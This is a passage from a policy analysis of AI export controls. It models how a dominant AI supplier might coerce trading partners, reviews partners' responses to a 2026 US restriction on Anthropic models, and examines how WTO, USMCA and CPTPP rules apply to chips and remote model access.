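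Suppose the probability p that the supplier later takes another 50 from the partner is 0.4. Relying on the supplier is then worth 60 to the partner, and building its own system is worth 70, so the partner builds and the supplier earns nothing. A treaty that cuts p to 0.1 makes relying worth 75, so the partner buys. The supplier's expected return rises from 0 to 25, made up of a fee of 20 and a one-in-ten chance of another 50. The partner gains 5 compared with building its own system.

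A large capability lead removes the motive to sign. Now suppose the partner's own system is worth only 50. The partner relies on the supplier even when p is 0.4, and the supplier expects 40. The same treaty reduces that to 25, a loss of 15. The partner gains exactly 15, so it cannot compensate the supplier and still benefit.

| Value of the partner's own system | Without the treaty | With the treaty | Supplier's gain |
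|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | Relies; supplier expects 40 | Relies; supplier expects 25 | −15 |
| Between 60 and 75 | Builds; supplier gets 0 | Relies; supplier expects 25 | +25 |
| Above 75 | Builds; supplier gets 0 | Builds; supplier gets 0 | 0 |

A treaty open to everyone would include partners from every row. The supplier would break even if the treaty had three partners from the middle row for every five from the top row. It would do better by making separate deals with the middle-row countries and promising nothing to the rest. A dominant state therefore has the least reason to promise anything to the countries most exposed to coercion.

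A growing lead may also make relying on the supplier less attractive, by making it harder to switch late. If the late replacement is worth 10 instead of 30, the supplier can extract 70, and at a p of 0.4 relying is worth only 52. A partner whose own system is worth 55 would have relied on the supplier before, but would now build that system. The size of the lead still matters a great deal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which covers agreements to restrict AI development itself, also suggests that states' incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next state.

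### The formal argument

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) presents an economic model of the hold-up argument. In the model, a dominant country, called the hegemon, sells a service to firms in many other countries. The main case is financial services such as payment systems. Foreign governments move first and can tax or subsidise what their firms buy. The hegemon then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it demand and cuts off any firm that refuses.

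A firm earns profit V with access to the hegemon's service and V° if it is cut off. It accepts a demand T from the hegemon if V − T is at least V°. The hegemon's power is the gap between V and V°. If nothing constrains the hegemon, it takes the whole gap, and the firm ends up with V° whether it accepts or refuses. The firm's government therefore tries to raise V° and ignores V. In the basic version of the model, a country's domestic service becomes more productive as more domestic firms use it, so every purchase from the hegemon lowers V°. The government's best policy is to subsidise the domestic service and keep its firms off the hegemon's service entirely. When every government does this, the hegemon has no one to threaten, and every country is worse off than if coercion had been impossible.

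If the hegemon promises in advance to take only a fixed share of V, firms keep the rest, so their governments again want V to be large and let them buy. Clayton and colleagues prove that if the share is positive but small enough, the hegemon earns more than it would without the promise, and the other countries gain too. Too large a share would drive governments back to their own systems. The hegemon still coerces its customers, but less, so the model supports a limit on coercion rather than a ban, which would earn the hegemon nothing. In the more general version, they do not show that a promise always benefits the hegemon, which has to weigh what it gives up against how far other governments relax their defences.

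Clayton and colleagues' economic model fits AI only in part. With prices fixed and no economies of scale or similar spillovers, a foreign government's best defence in the model is to do nothing, because it can no longer improve its firms' fallback. AI does have economies of scale, since a developer spends about the same on training a model whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. But people join a payment system largely because everyone else is on it, and this matters much less for AI, because a company can split its tasks between models. The economic model also has only one hegemon, so partners cannot turn to China. And it assumes that the hegemon keeps its promise, which is the hardest thing for a treaty to achieve.

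A second result, about market share, is easier to apply. Suppose the hegemon controls a share ω of a country's foreign supply of some input and cuts off that supply. The price index for foreign supply rises by a factor of (1/(1 − ω))<sup>1/(σ − 1)</sup>, where σ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier with another. If σ is 2, the price rises 20-fold when the hegemon's share was 95 per cent, but 6.7-fold when it was 85 per cent. Partners can therefore remove much of a near-monopolist's power by moving a tenth of their foreign purchases elsewhere, even to an inferior supplier. A dominant state that provokes them to do so may lose most of its leverage long before anyone matches its technology. Clayton and colleagues used 2019 data to estimate this kind of power for finance and for other goods and services, but not for AI.

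### Ikenberry's post-war settlements

Political scientists had long made a similar argument from history. The best-known version is John Ikenberry's *After Victory*, a study of the postwar settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A country that has just won a major war could dominate the others, and they know it. Ikenberry argues that the winner often does better to accept limits on its power, through institutions that give weaker states a say, in exchange for those states joining an order that suits it. The winner gives up some immediate gains but keeps a favourable order after its lead has faded. He thinks democracies are better than other states at making such commitments.

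Ikenberry expects a wide gap in power to make this bargain easier for the leader, but in the worked example a wide gap removes the leader's motive to accept it. The conclusions differ because the example covers a single decision, while Ikenberry's winner is looking decades ahead. An American government that expects Chinese or open models to catch up has a reason to sign early, while other states will still give something in return for its promise. If it expects its lead to grow, it has a reason to wait.

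Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises the book as a first step but doubts its main idea, that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization bind a great power. The United States supported his view when it imposed an embargo on Nicaragua in 1985 despite the two countries' 1956 friendship treaty.

### Making the promise believable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how a state could get others to believe such a promise. They suppose that the United States might develop AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other countries, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. They are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, but rivals might act on the fear of it. Here the United States would restrain itself to avoid a war, whereas in the hold-up argument a state does so to keep customers.

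Patell and Guest discuss four kinds of costly signal:

- Tying hands: the state pays a cost only if it breaks its promise, for example in reputation.
- Sunk costs: it pays at once, whatever it does later, as when a country mobilises troops.
- Instalment costs: it pays in the future, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign base.
- Reducible costs: it pays at once and recovers the money by keeping its word, as with assets in escrow.

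A country that is about to become much stronger has trouble making credible commitments. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial once AI has made the state far richer and more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. They also describe a type-shift problem, in which a state's intentions change because new officials take over or the same officials want more once they can have it.

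In one formal model, tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. When it is, aggressive and restrained states both make the promise and keep it, so other countries learn nothing about intentions from the promise and have to rely on the penalty. Sunk costs don't work at all in the model, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does and so will incur them too.

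The point about sunk costs applies to trade. In the worked example, an honest supplier earns 20 from a partner's trust and an opportunist can earn up to 70. An opportunist would therefore be at least as willing as an honest supplier to pay for a lavish summit or a new data centre in Frankfurt. The data centre should reassure the partner only if the supplier would lose it by breaking its word.

Tying hands is much easier in trade, though, because the penalty only has to match a gain of 50, whereas no ordinary penalty could match the gains from dominating the world. Reputation also matters more. Patell and Guest worry that a state with an overwhelming advantage might stop caring what others think of it, but a state that merely leads in AI still needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and future customers. The power-shift problem remains in a milder form, because if the supplier's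 lead grows and late switching becomes harder, it can extract more, and a penalty fixed in today's money becomes too small.

Patell and Guest's more ambitious idea is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make the feared action impossible. The United States might build only AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them whoever asks. This faces severe obstacles, because developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, rivals could not rule out a hidden system, and a safe model might help build an unsafe successor. A much simpler version is possible in trade, because a supplier that hands over a model's weights can no longer switch the model off. Chinese developers who publish their weights have in effect given this guarantee for every model they have released, but not for future ones. American developers would be giving away their most valuable asset, so they would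 be more likely to do this with older models.

A trading partner that resents a licence condition will look for another supplier rather than go to war. Switching takes years and worries Washington much less than an attack would. Washington therefore has less incentive to restrain itself in trade than when it faces a threat of war, even though its promise of restraint is easier to make credible.

A dominant state can agree to restraint and still keep its lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building enforceable limits into AI chips, compares two promises a leading state could make. It could preserve the balance of power by holding back its technology or sharing it, or it could guarantee only that its AI development will not threaten other states' security. The paper predicts that leading states will strongly prefer the narrower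 guarantee if they can make it credible. A treaty against coercion has the same appeal, because it would limit only what members do with a lead.

### Rivals, elections and secret models

A government that worries about its position relative to others may refuse a deal that benefits both sides if the other side gains more. This is a weak objection to deals with allies. In the example, the treaty that persuades a hesitant partner gives the supplier 25 and the partner 5, so the supplier would refuse only if it minded each unit of the partner's gain more than five times as much as it valued a unit of its own. The objection is strong for rivals, because Washington restricts chips for China to hold back Chinese capabilities, and a promise of supply would defeat that purpose. The hold-up argument therefore supports promises to middle powers but hardly any to a rival. The two are hard to separate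 in practice, because a Malaysian data centre can rent its American chips to a Chinese company. A promise to Malaysia would have to allow controls on such rentals.

Elections are a harder problem for the United States. The Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and four months later its successor announced that it was ending the rule. A partner deciding whether to rely on American AI has to consider every U.S. government it will face over the life of the investment. If it thinks a government with a p of 0.05 and one with a p of 0.35 are equally likely, its average p is 0.2, and it no longer prefers to rely on American AI. This is true even if the president who signed the treaty was sincere. A treaty can help by binding that president's successors, but only if leaving it is slow or damaging to the United States.

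Secrecy matters less for supply promises than for the promises that Patell and Guest discuss, since customers notice at once when a supplier cuts them off. But they cannot easily tell whether they are getting the supplier's best model. The Straits Times editorial foresees a hierarchy of access, in which America guards the most capable models, offers allies the next best and sells everyone else a weakened version. It compares this to America's decision to keep the F-22 fighter for itself and sell its allies the F-35. A government could honour a promise to supply every released model and still keep its advantage in unreleased ones. To promise access to its best model, it would have to disclose what that model is, which it has military reasons to avoid.

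Secrecy also complicates the decision to sign. The dominant state knows more than its partners about how far ahead its laboratories are, and in the example it gains from a treaty only if the partner's own system would be fairly good. A partner offered a treaty could therefore reasonably infer that its own prospects are better than it had thought, and become more willing to build a system.

### What partners did after June 2026

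The June 2026 directive gave other countries a fresh reason to fear dependence, even if coercing them was not its aim. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026), published two days later, reports that the Commission's spokesman called the episode a further illustration of Europe's need for technological sovereignty. But the Commission had already presented its sovereignty proposals a week earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, a Bulgarian summary of a Politico report. The same report says that President Trump's conduct over Greenland and the EU–US trade deal had created momentum for reducing dependence before the directive.

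Companies responded mainly by spreading their purchases across suppliers. Reuters' *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* quotes executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision, who said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. It reports that the restrictions were speeding this up. Diversifying costs little and may remove much of a supplier's leverage, if the formula for market share is roughly right. But some of it replaces dependence on America with dependence on China. Siemens uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and the head of the French cloud company OVHcloud complained that the only open models left worth using were Chinese.

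Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* is more sceptical and quotes a researcher who thinks most European businesses still put performance ahead of sovereignty. Its main examples are cloud partnerships that Thales and Telefónica signed with Google in May, before the directive, so they don't show how companies reacted to it. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), Clayton and colleagues give a reason companies might worry less than governments. A company that gives in to a foreign demand considers only its own costs, and the hegemon can exploit the difference between those costs and what the demand is worth to the hegemon.

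European experts disagreed about what governments should do. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to develop and run its own models, and Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, who thinks Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts, data-centre investment and credible trade threats. Austria leaned towards the second approach, urging the EU to look into hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Hosting would give Europe some leverage, because AI developers are short of computing power. It would not remove the risk of losing access, because the June directive was addressed to Anthropic, an American company, and would have bound it wherever its servers were.

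The larger projects appear in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026). In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is developing models for robotics and industry, but its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. According to the South Korean government, the research group Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable AI models. But work on these must have begun before the directive, and South Korea had already produced eight such models in 2025. On 30 July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. It had spoken of €20 billion in February 2025. Three months is too short to build a data centre, but the hold-up argument does not predict a shrinking budget.

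The EU also moved closer to Washington in late June, when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led AI supply chain initiative with 24 signatories. The initiative is meant partly to protect its signatories against Chinese pressure. Here China is the dominant state, and its partners are understandably looking for alternatives because of its controls on rare earths.

Washington may have found an easier way to keep its partners than promising restraint. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, in which the State Department would tell governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover projects that middle powers run among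 themselves. In the worked example, pressure that lowered the value of a partner's own system from 70 to 50 would raise the supplier's expected return from 0 to 40, compared with 25 under the treaty. The hegemon in Clayton and colleagues' model has the same incentive and uses its demands to steer foreign firms away from their domestic services.

Partners' dependence on the United States varies by product. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, judged in June that the short-term harm to Europe would be modest, because OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 remained available and open models were only months behind. He expected the harm to grow if the restrictions lasted and the gap widened. Partners can therefore stop relying on the United States for everyday models, which gives Washington a commercial reason to reassure them. They have far fewer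 substitutes for advanced chips and the most capable cyberdefence models, so the United States has the least to gain from a treaty in those areas.

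## What World Trade Organization law already forbids

As members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the United States and China are both bound by the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which forbids most restrictions on exports of goods, including chips. The WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) probably covers the use of a model over the internet, but it has no general rule against export restrictions. The United States has restricted exports of both goods and services. A government may be able to justify a breach of the GATT under the security exception in Article XXI.

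### Chips under the GATT

Article XI of the GATT forbids members from restricting exports to each other through "quotas, import or export licences or other measures". A licence requirement with a presumption of denial plainly falls under this rule. Case-by-case review does too, because officials may refuse a licence.

A GATT panel applied Article XI to chips in 1988. Japan had agreed with the United States two years earlier to stop its chipmakers selling below cost in other countries, and the European Economic Community complained. The panel found that Japan had restricted exports by informally pressing its companies over prices, though no Japanese law obliged them to comply, and by taking up to three months to issue licences. On that reasoning, the United States could breach Article XI if its officials pressed a chip company to hold back a shipment, even without a formal order.

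The article has an exception for temporary measures against a critical shortage of an essential product. The certificate that BIS requires for exports of Nvidia's H200 also concerns supply, but BIS introduced it without declaring a critical shortage or setting an end date.

Two other articles forbid discrimination. Article I, the "most-favoured-nation" rule, requires a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country to give the same advantage to like goods bound for every other member. It covers export charges and "all rules and formalities" connected with exporting (Adlung 2014, *Export Policies and the General Agreement on Trade in Services*). Article XIII bars a member from restricting exports of a product to one member unless it similarly restricts exports of that product to all other countries. The Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups, was incompatible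 with both articles. So is the part of the November 2026 rule that singles out Malaysia and four other countries. That rule's exception for buyers with American headquarters is harder to challenge, because Articles I and XIII forbid discrimination between destinations, and exports to a Malaysian buyer and an American buyer in Johor have the same destination.

In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) similarly but more cautiously concludes that export controls on AI chips could violate the norm of non-discrimination. She calls American policy towards China an extreme example of governments favouring their own AI industries, but notes that trade agreements let governments depart from the rules for reasons such as national security.

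Tariff commitments forbid less. Article II requires each member to keep its import duties within ceilings negotiated with other members. These ceilings limit the use of tariffs as a threat, but they rarely apply to exports, and Article XI expressly allows members to tax them. A member may therefore tax chip exports heavily if the rate is the same for every destination. The 25 per cent charge on H200s for China fails that condition. If customs officials collect it as an import duty when the chips enter the United States for testing, it raises a second problem, because the United States promised zero duties on semiconductors in the Information Technology Agreement of 1996.

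China has less freedom here than the United States. When it joined the WTO in 2001, it gave up export duties on all but a short list of products, and in 2014 it lost a case over its duties and quotas on rare earths. Its current licensing rules for gallium, germanium and rare earths are open to the same Article XI claim as the American rules on chips. In the closest recent case, recorded in antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries*, South Korea requested a panel on Japanese licensing requirements for chipmaking materials, including fluorinated polyimide and resist polymers. The two governments settled in 2023, before any panel ruled.

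Article X of the GATT also requires members to publish trade rules "of general application" promptly and to administer them uniformly, impartially and reasonably. An "is informed" letter from BIS to a single chip seller may fall outside the duty to publish, since a panel could treat it as an individual order. That argument would be much weaker if BIS sent the same letter to every large seller.

### Remote access under the GATS

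Article XI of the GATT covers only "products", and no product crosses the border when someone in Berlin uses an American model remotely. The US government called such access an export in June 2026, but that classification in American law does not make the model's answers products under Article XI. Downloaded model weights are a less certain case, because WTO members have never agreed whether electronic transmissions are goods or services.

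The GATS applies to "measures by Members affecting trade in services", and its definition of cross-border supply covers services supplied from one member's territory into another's. Adlung notes that this wording does not specify a direction, so outgoing services are within the agreement's scope. The agreement's obligations are much narrower than its scope. It has no equivalent of GATT Article XI, and a member that has made no specific commitment for a type of service may ban all trade in it.

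Specific commitments do not help foreign customers much either. Each member lists the services it will open and the limits it keeps. For a listed service, Article XVI forbids certain restrictions, such as quotas on suppliers or output, and Article XVII forbids treating foreign suppliers worse than domestic ones. Both articles protect only the services and suppliers "of any other Member", as does the most-favoured-nation rule in Article II. Because Anthropic is an American supplier, the United States may stop it from serving foreigners even if the country has made a full commitment on computer services, and may let Britons use a model that it denies to Brazilians. WTO guidelines from 2001 support this reading, since they describe a commitment on cross-border supply as covering services that enter the country making the commitment.

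Two panels have applied the GATS to exports, but only those of foreign-owned companies. In *Mexico – Telecoms* (2004) and *China – Electronic Payment Services* (2012), they held that a commitment to let foreign suppliers set up in a country also covers what those suppliers sell abroad from there. If a French AI company opened an American subsidiary and served Brazilian customers from it, a full US commitment would bar Washington from capping those sales. Adlung concludes that both decisions leave members free to restrict their own suppliers.

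Adlung wrote in 2014 that the lack of limits on discrimination between foreign customers "might be viewed as a gap", and added that he knew of no trade friction arising from it. The June 2026 directive caused such friction. His is only one scholar's reading, and neither panel had to decide whether a state may ban its own firms from exporting services. But the words "of any other Member" make a direct challenge difficult, so a government that wanted to challenge the directive would need a more indirect claim.

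One possible argument relies on national treatment, the rule in Article XVII against any measure that worsens the conditions of competition for foreign suppliers of a listed service. Suppose a German company sells American customers software built on Fable 5. A directive that cuts off foreigners would leave its American competitors with the better model. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, has taken a broad view of which measures count as "affecting" the supply of services. The argument would be weak for June 2026, though, because Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too. It would also not help a Munich hospital that only uses the model.

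The November rule is more open to legal challenge. A Malaysian data centre that rents computing power to a Chinese company is a foreign supplier of a service, so Malaysia could argue that the most-favoured-nation rule forbids the United States to burden Malaysian operators more than Japanese ones. The definition of cross-border supply does not expressly require the service to be supplied from or to the United States. Malaysia would thus have claims under both agreements, while a foreign user of an American model has almost none.

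| Measure | Chips (GATT) | Remote use of a model (GATS) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or licence requirement for domestic exporters | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Different rules for different customer countries | Forbidden | Allowed for domestic suppliers |
| Charge on exports | Allowed if equal for all destinations (China has promised more) | Allowed for domestic suppliers |
| Limits on exports by a foreign-owned company in the country | Forbidden | Often forbidden if the country has made a commitment |

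The table leaves out the exceptions in both agreements.

### The promise to stop judging alone

WTO law also contains the main precedent for a treaty that restrains American unilateralism. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade official, investigate a foreign trade practice, judge it unfair and respond with tariffs. In the 1980s the United States used it against Japan over semiconductors and against Brazil over pharmaceuticals. American officials complained that they had little choice, because the old GATT procedure let the government that lost a case block the ruling.

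The Uruguay Round dealt with both problems in the Dispute Settlement Understanding. Panel rulings now take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. In return, Article 23 requires a member seeking redress for a breach of WTO rules to use the WTO's procedures. The member may not decide for itself that another member has broken the rules, or retaliate until the members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, authorise it.

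Congress kept Section 301 in force. The statute required USTR to decide whether a foreign government had denied American rights, and to do so within 18 months of opening an investigation or 30 days after the WTO case ended, whichever came first. Of the first 26 WTO disputes that produced a ruling, 17 took longer than 18 months. The European Communities, as the EU was then called in the WTO, argued that the law itself therefore breached Article 23, however USTR applied it.

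The WTO panel that heard the case in 1999 agreed at first. It compared the statute to a farmer who promises his neighbours that he will always call the police on trespassers, then puts up a sign threatening to shoot them. Even if he never fires, the neighbours have lost some of the security his promise gave them. The panel considered the statute's wording a serious threat and, on its face, a breach.

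The panel nevertheless cleared the United States because of two undertakings. The first was the Statement of Administrative Action, which the Clinton administration sent to Congress with the Uruguay Round legislation in 1994 and which Congress approved. In it, the administration said that USTR would base any finding of a WTO violation on rulings the WTO had adopted, and would ask for authority before retaliating. The second was a series of assurances from American lawyers, which the panel described as given "explicitly, officially, repeatedly and unconditionally". The panel added that its finding that the law complied would no longer hold if any branch of the US government withdrew the undertakings.

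The undertakings had two weaknesses. First, they rested on the executive's promise about how it would use a power that the statute still gave it, and the 1994 legislation preserved authority under Section 301 except where it specifically provided otherwise. Second, they covered only disputes about WTO rights. The same Statement of Administrative Action assured Congress that future administrations need not become more reluctant to use Section 301 sanctions. The panel conceded that some of this language was ambivalent, but read it as mainly about practices that WTO agreements did not cover.

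The United States mostly kept its promise. USTR told the panel that it had "never once" found a denial of GATT or WTO rights without basing the finding on GATT or WTO proceedings, and the panel found the evidence against this claim insufficient. One lapse came in March 1999, during a dispute over European banana imports, when USTR began to hold European goods liable for possible 100 per cent duties before the WTO's arbitrators had finished. Another panel later ruled that this breached Article 23. Still, according to Bloomberg's *China Wins Section 301 WTO Case* (2020), Section 301 largely fell out of favour once the United States had agreed to go through the WTO first.

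### The tariffs of 2018

The restraint lasted about 23 years, until July 2018. That March, USTR had published a report accusing China of forcing foreign companies to hand over technology. Washington took one part of the complaint, about patent licensing, to the WTO and responded to the rest unilaterally with tariffs. According to USTR's *Tariff Measures on Certain Goods from China*, the United States imposed a 25 per cent duty on a first list of Chinese goods from 6 July and a 10 per cent duty on a second list from 24 September. The lists covered about $34 billion and $200 billion of trade, respectively.

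China complained at once, citing Article 23 as well as the GATT. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2020) defended the tariffs by arguing that China's conduct was "not addressed by current WTO rules" but was "contrary to basic moral standards". The GATT has an exception for measures necessary to protect public morals, but the panel rejected this defence on 15 September 2020. According to Allen & Overy's *WTO Panel issues ruling on U.S. tariffs against China*, the panel found that the tariffs were discriminatory and exceeded what the United States had promised. The panel did not rule on Article 23.

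The United States appealed that October, when the Appellate Body no longer had enough members to hear the case. The ruling never took effect, and USTR still lists the dispute as pending. In its public response, USTR credited the tariffs with producing the "Phase One" trade agreement that China had signed earlier in the year, so from Washington's point of view, breaking the rules had worked.

The limited scope of the 1994 bargain explains the American tariffs better than the collapse of the Appellate Body, which explains why the ruling had no effect but came after July 2018, when the body could still hear appeals. The United States had given up unilateral punishment in exchange for enforceable rules, but by 2018 its main grievance concerned conduct it thought those rules did not cover. It could act because Section 301 was still law and the undertakings, read narrowly, did not apply. The threat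 of punishment did not deter it either. China imposed its own tariffs on American goods without waiting for the WTO's permission, the kind of response the Statement of Administrative Action had told Congress to expect.

A dominant state mostly kept a promise of restraint for two decades, which is encouraging for a treaty on AI. But the promise held only while the rules covered what that state cared about, and in AI that could be a short time. American controls moved from chips to model access to rented computing power within a few years, so a treaty that listed forbidden measures in 2022 would have missed the controls on model access and rented computing power.

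Article 23 would do little to stop a state from cutting off access to its AI models over another country's AI law. If the United States decided unilaterally that the EU's AI Act broke WTO rules and denied Europeans access to American models as punishment, the decision would breach Article 23. But it could probably avoid the article by instead calling the Act "unreasonable", a separate ground for action under Section 301. The cut-off itself would break no GATS obligation in most cases.

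The United States is using Section 301 again. In November 2026 the Dispute Settlement Body considered Brazil's request for a panel on American duties that followed two Section 301 investigations, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

### China's complaint about chip controls

On 12 December 2022, two months after BIS introduced the American chip controls, China requested consultations over them, the first step in a WTO case. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the claims in the dispute, known as DS615. The main ones are that the controls restrict exports (Article XI), discriminate against China (Article I) and breach the duties of publication and fair administration (Article X). China also cited the WTO agreements on investment measures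 and intellectual property. Under the GATS it cited only Article VI, on the fair administration of domestic regulation. Its omission of Articles II and XVI fits Adlung's reading of them.

The case has hardly progressed. Taiwan and Russia asked to join the consultations, and Taipei Times (2023) reported that the United States refused Russia's request because of its invasion of Ukraine. In January 2026 USTR still listed the dispute as pending, with no panel and no entry after February 2023.

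China may have good reasons not to pursue the dispute further. A panel ruling under Article XI against American chip licences would give other governments an argument against Chinese licences for rare earths. A victory would also have little effect if the United States appealed, as it did over the tariffs.

### Appeals without judges

The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. The United States began blocking appointments during the first Trump administration and continued under Biden, and the body has been unable to take new appeals since December 2019. American officials from both parties complained that the judges missed deadlines, treated their earlier decisions as binding precedent and exceeded the powers WTO members had given them. On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the start of the selection process for the 100th time, according to *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body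 Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026).

WTO panels still rule against the United States. In January 2026 one supported a Chinese complaint about American tax credits for clean energy and recommended that the United States withdraw them by 1 October. The Business Times' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026) noted that an American appeal would prevent a final ruling. A country that won a case about chips would face the same obstacle, and without an adopted ruling it could not obtain permission to retaliate.

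In 2020, some members set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Participants agree in advance to send appeals between them to arbitrators, whose decisions bind both sides. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, analysed the procedure after its first appeal award, which concerned Colombian duties on European frozen fries.

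Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025) reported that 58 WTO members with 59.5 per cent of world trade belonged to the MPIA in October 2025, counting the EU's member states separately. Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova joined in early 2026. The list of participants in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) includes China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil, Malaysia and Singapore. The United States is not on the list, nor are Taiwan, South Korea and India.

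This leaves export controls that affect AI unevenly covered. Japan or the EU could challenge China's rare-earth licences before a panel and then in a binding appeal, although China could still invoke the security exception. China could use the same procedure against Dutch or Japanese controls on chipmaking machines. No government can use it against American controls on chips or for a complaint about Taiwanese exports.

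The United States has no obvious reason to join the MPIA. Pelc, in *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?*, finds that governments take part mainly to be able to bring challenges, and the United States would also have to accept challenges to its own measures. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, hope all WTO members will eventually adopt the arrangement but expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years.

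Reform talks in 2026 have not changed this. When trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March, participants in the MPIA again called for a working dispute system. In October a two-day meeting of the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, ended without a concrete decision on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Members also failed to revive their lapsed 1998 moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, so governments may now tax digital imports, possibly including downloaded models, unless another agreement forbids it.

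## Regional trade agreements and bilateral technology deals

Governments that cannot agree in the WTO can still make promises to a few partners. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, forbids its members to charge duties or other fees on digital products they import from or export to one another electronically. The United States therefore could not impose a charge like the one on H200s when a Canadian company downloads a model from an American company.

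Few trade agreements mention AI. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, count 18 that deal with it to some extent. The 2020 digital economy agreement between Australia and Singapore was the first to give AI a separate article. Most AI clauses commit the parties only to try to cooperate or exchange information. A country that loses access to a model would do better to rely on the older, more general rules on moving data across borders.

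### The USMCA and a Canadian company

Article 19.11 of the USMCA begins, "No Party shall prohibit or restrict the cross-border transfer of information". The duty applies to electronic transfers for the business of a "covered person", which includes investors and service suppliers of the member countries. Most of finance falls under a separate chapter. If the US government repeated the June directive, a software company in Toronto could lose the American model its product runs on.

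The definition covers the Toronto company because it sells a service. It also seems to cover the American developer, because the USMCA refers to a service supplier "of a Party" and the United States is a Party. The GATS, by contrast, protects only other members' suppliers. Read literally, the USMCA article obliges the United States to let information cross the border for Anthropic's own business, and Canada may complain if it does not.

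The harder issue is whether a cut-off restricts a "transfer of information". Canada would argue that it does, because the prompt sent to the United States and the answer sent back are both information. American lawyers would reply that the directive controlled access to a product and left Canadians free to send any data they liked, and that negotiators wrote the article to let companies move data such as customer records between offices. Canada's reading fits the words better, since the answer is all that the customer buys. But it would make a rule about data limit export controls on every online service, and a panel might hesitate to adopt it for that reason.

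The article allows a restriction that is "necessary to achieve a legitimate public policy objective", if it does not discriminate arbitrarily and restricts transfers no more than the objective requires. Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate objective. But the June directive may not have been necessary if, as Anthropic reported, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier also suggests that a narrower remedy was possible, although Anthropic took more than two weeks to produce it.

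Canada's best evidence would come from the last days of June, when, as Chatham House notes, only American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5. An American security company among them could use the model while its Canadian competitors could not. Under a footnote to Article 19.11, the exception does not cover a measure that treats transfers differently solely because they cross a border, if this harms the competitive position of another member's suppliers. The United States would answer that it had chosen organisations it trusted and that the border had not affected its choice.

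Canada's claim is stronger than any it would have under the GATS, but the United States could still invoke the USMCA's security exception or withdraw from the agreement on six months' notice.

### The CPTPP as a base

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) has a similar rule in Article 14.11, under which each member "shall allow the cross-border transfer of information by electronic means" for the business of a covered person. The exception is a little looser, and members also acknowledge at the start of the article that each may have its own regulatory requirements.

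Japan, Canada, the United Kingdom, Malaysia and Singapore belong to the CPTPP. The United States withdrew from its predecessor in January 2017, and China applied to join in 2021 but is not a member. A new CPTPP rule against cut-offs would therefore not bind the United States or China, the states most able to impose them. Members could use the agreement to adopt a common definition of coercion, and perhaps a common response. Because an applicant needs their consent, they could also demand a promise on rare earths as a condition of Chinese entry. Admitting China carries a risk for Canada and Mexico, because Article 32.10 of the USMCA lets the other members end that agreement with a country that enters a free trade agreement with a "non-market country", and Washington regards China as one.

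Kushe and Mugdha propose a more modest clause that members could add to almost any trade agreement. It would require governments to notify their partners before introducing export controls on chips or computing infrastructure, except in "urgent national security circumstances". This exception would probably make the requirement ineffective. American officials could have invoked it for both the June directive, which took effect immediately, and the November rule, which took effect three days after the Commerce Department announced it.

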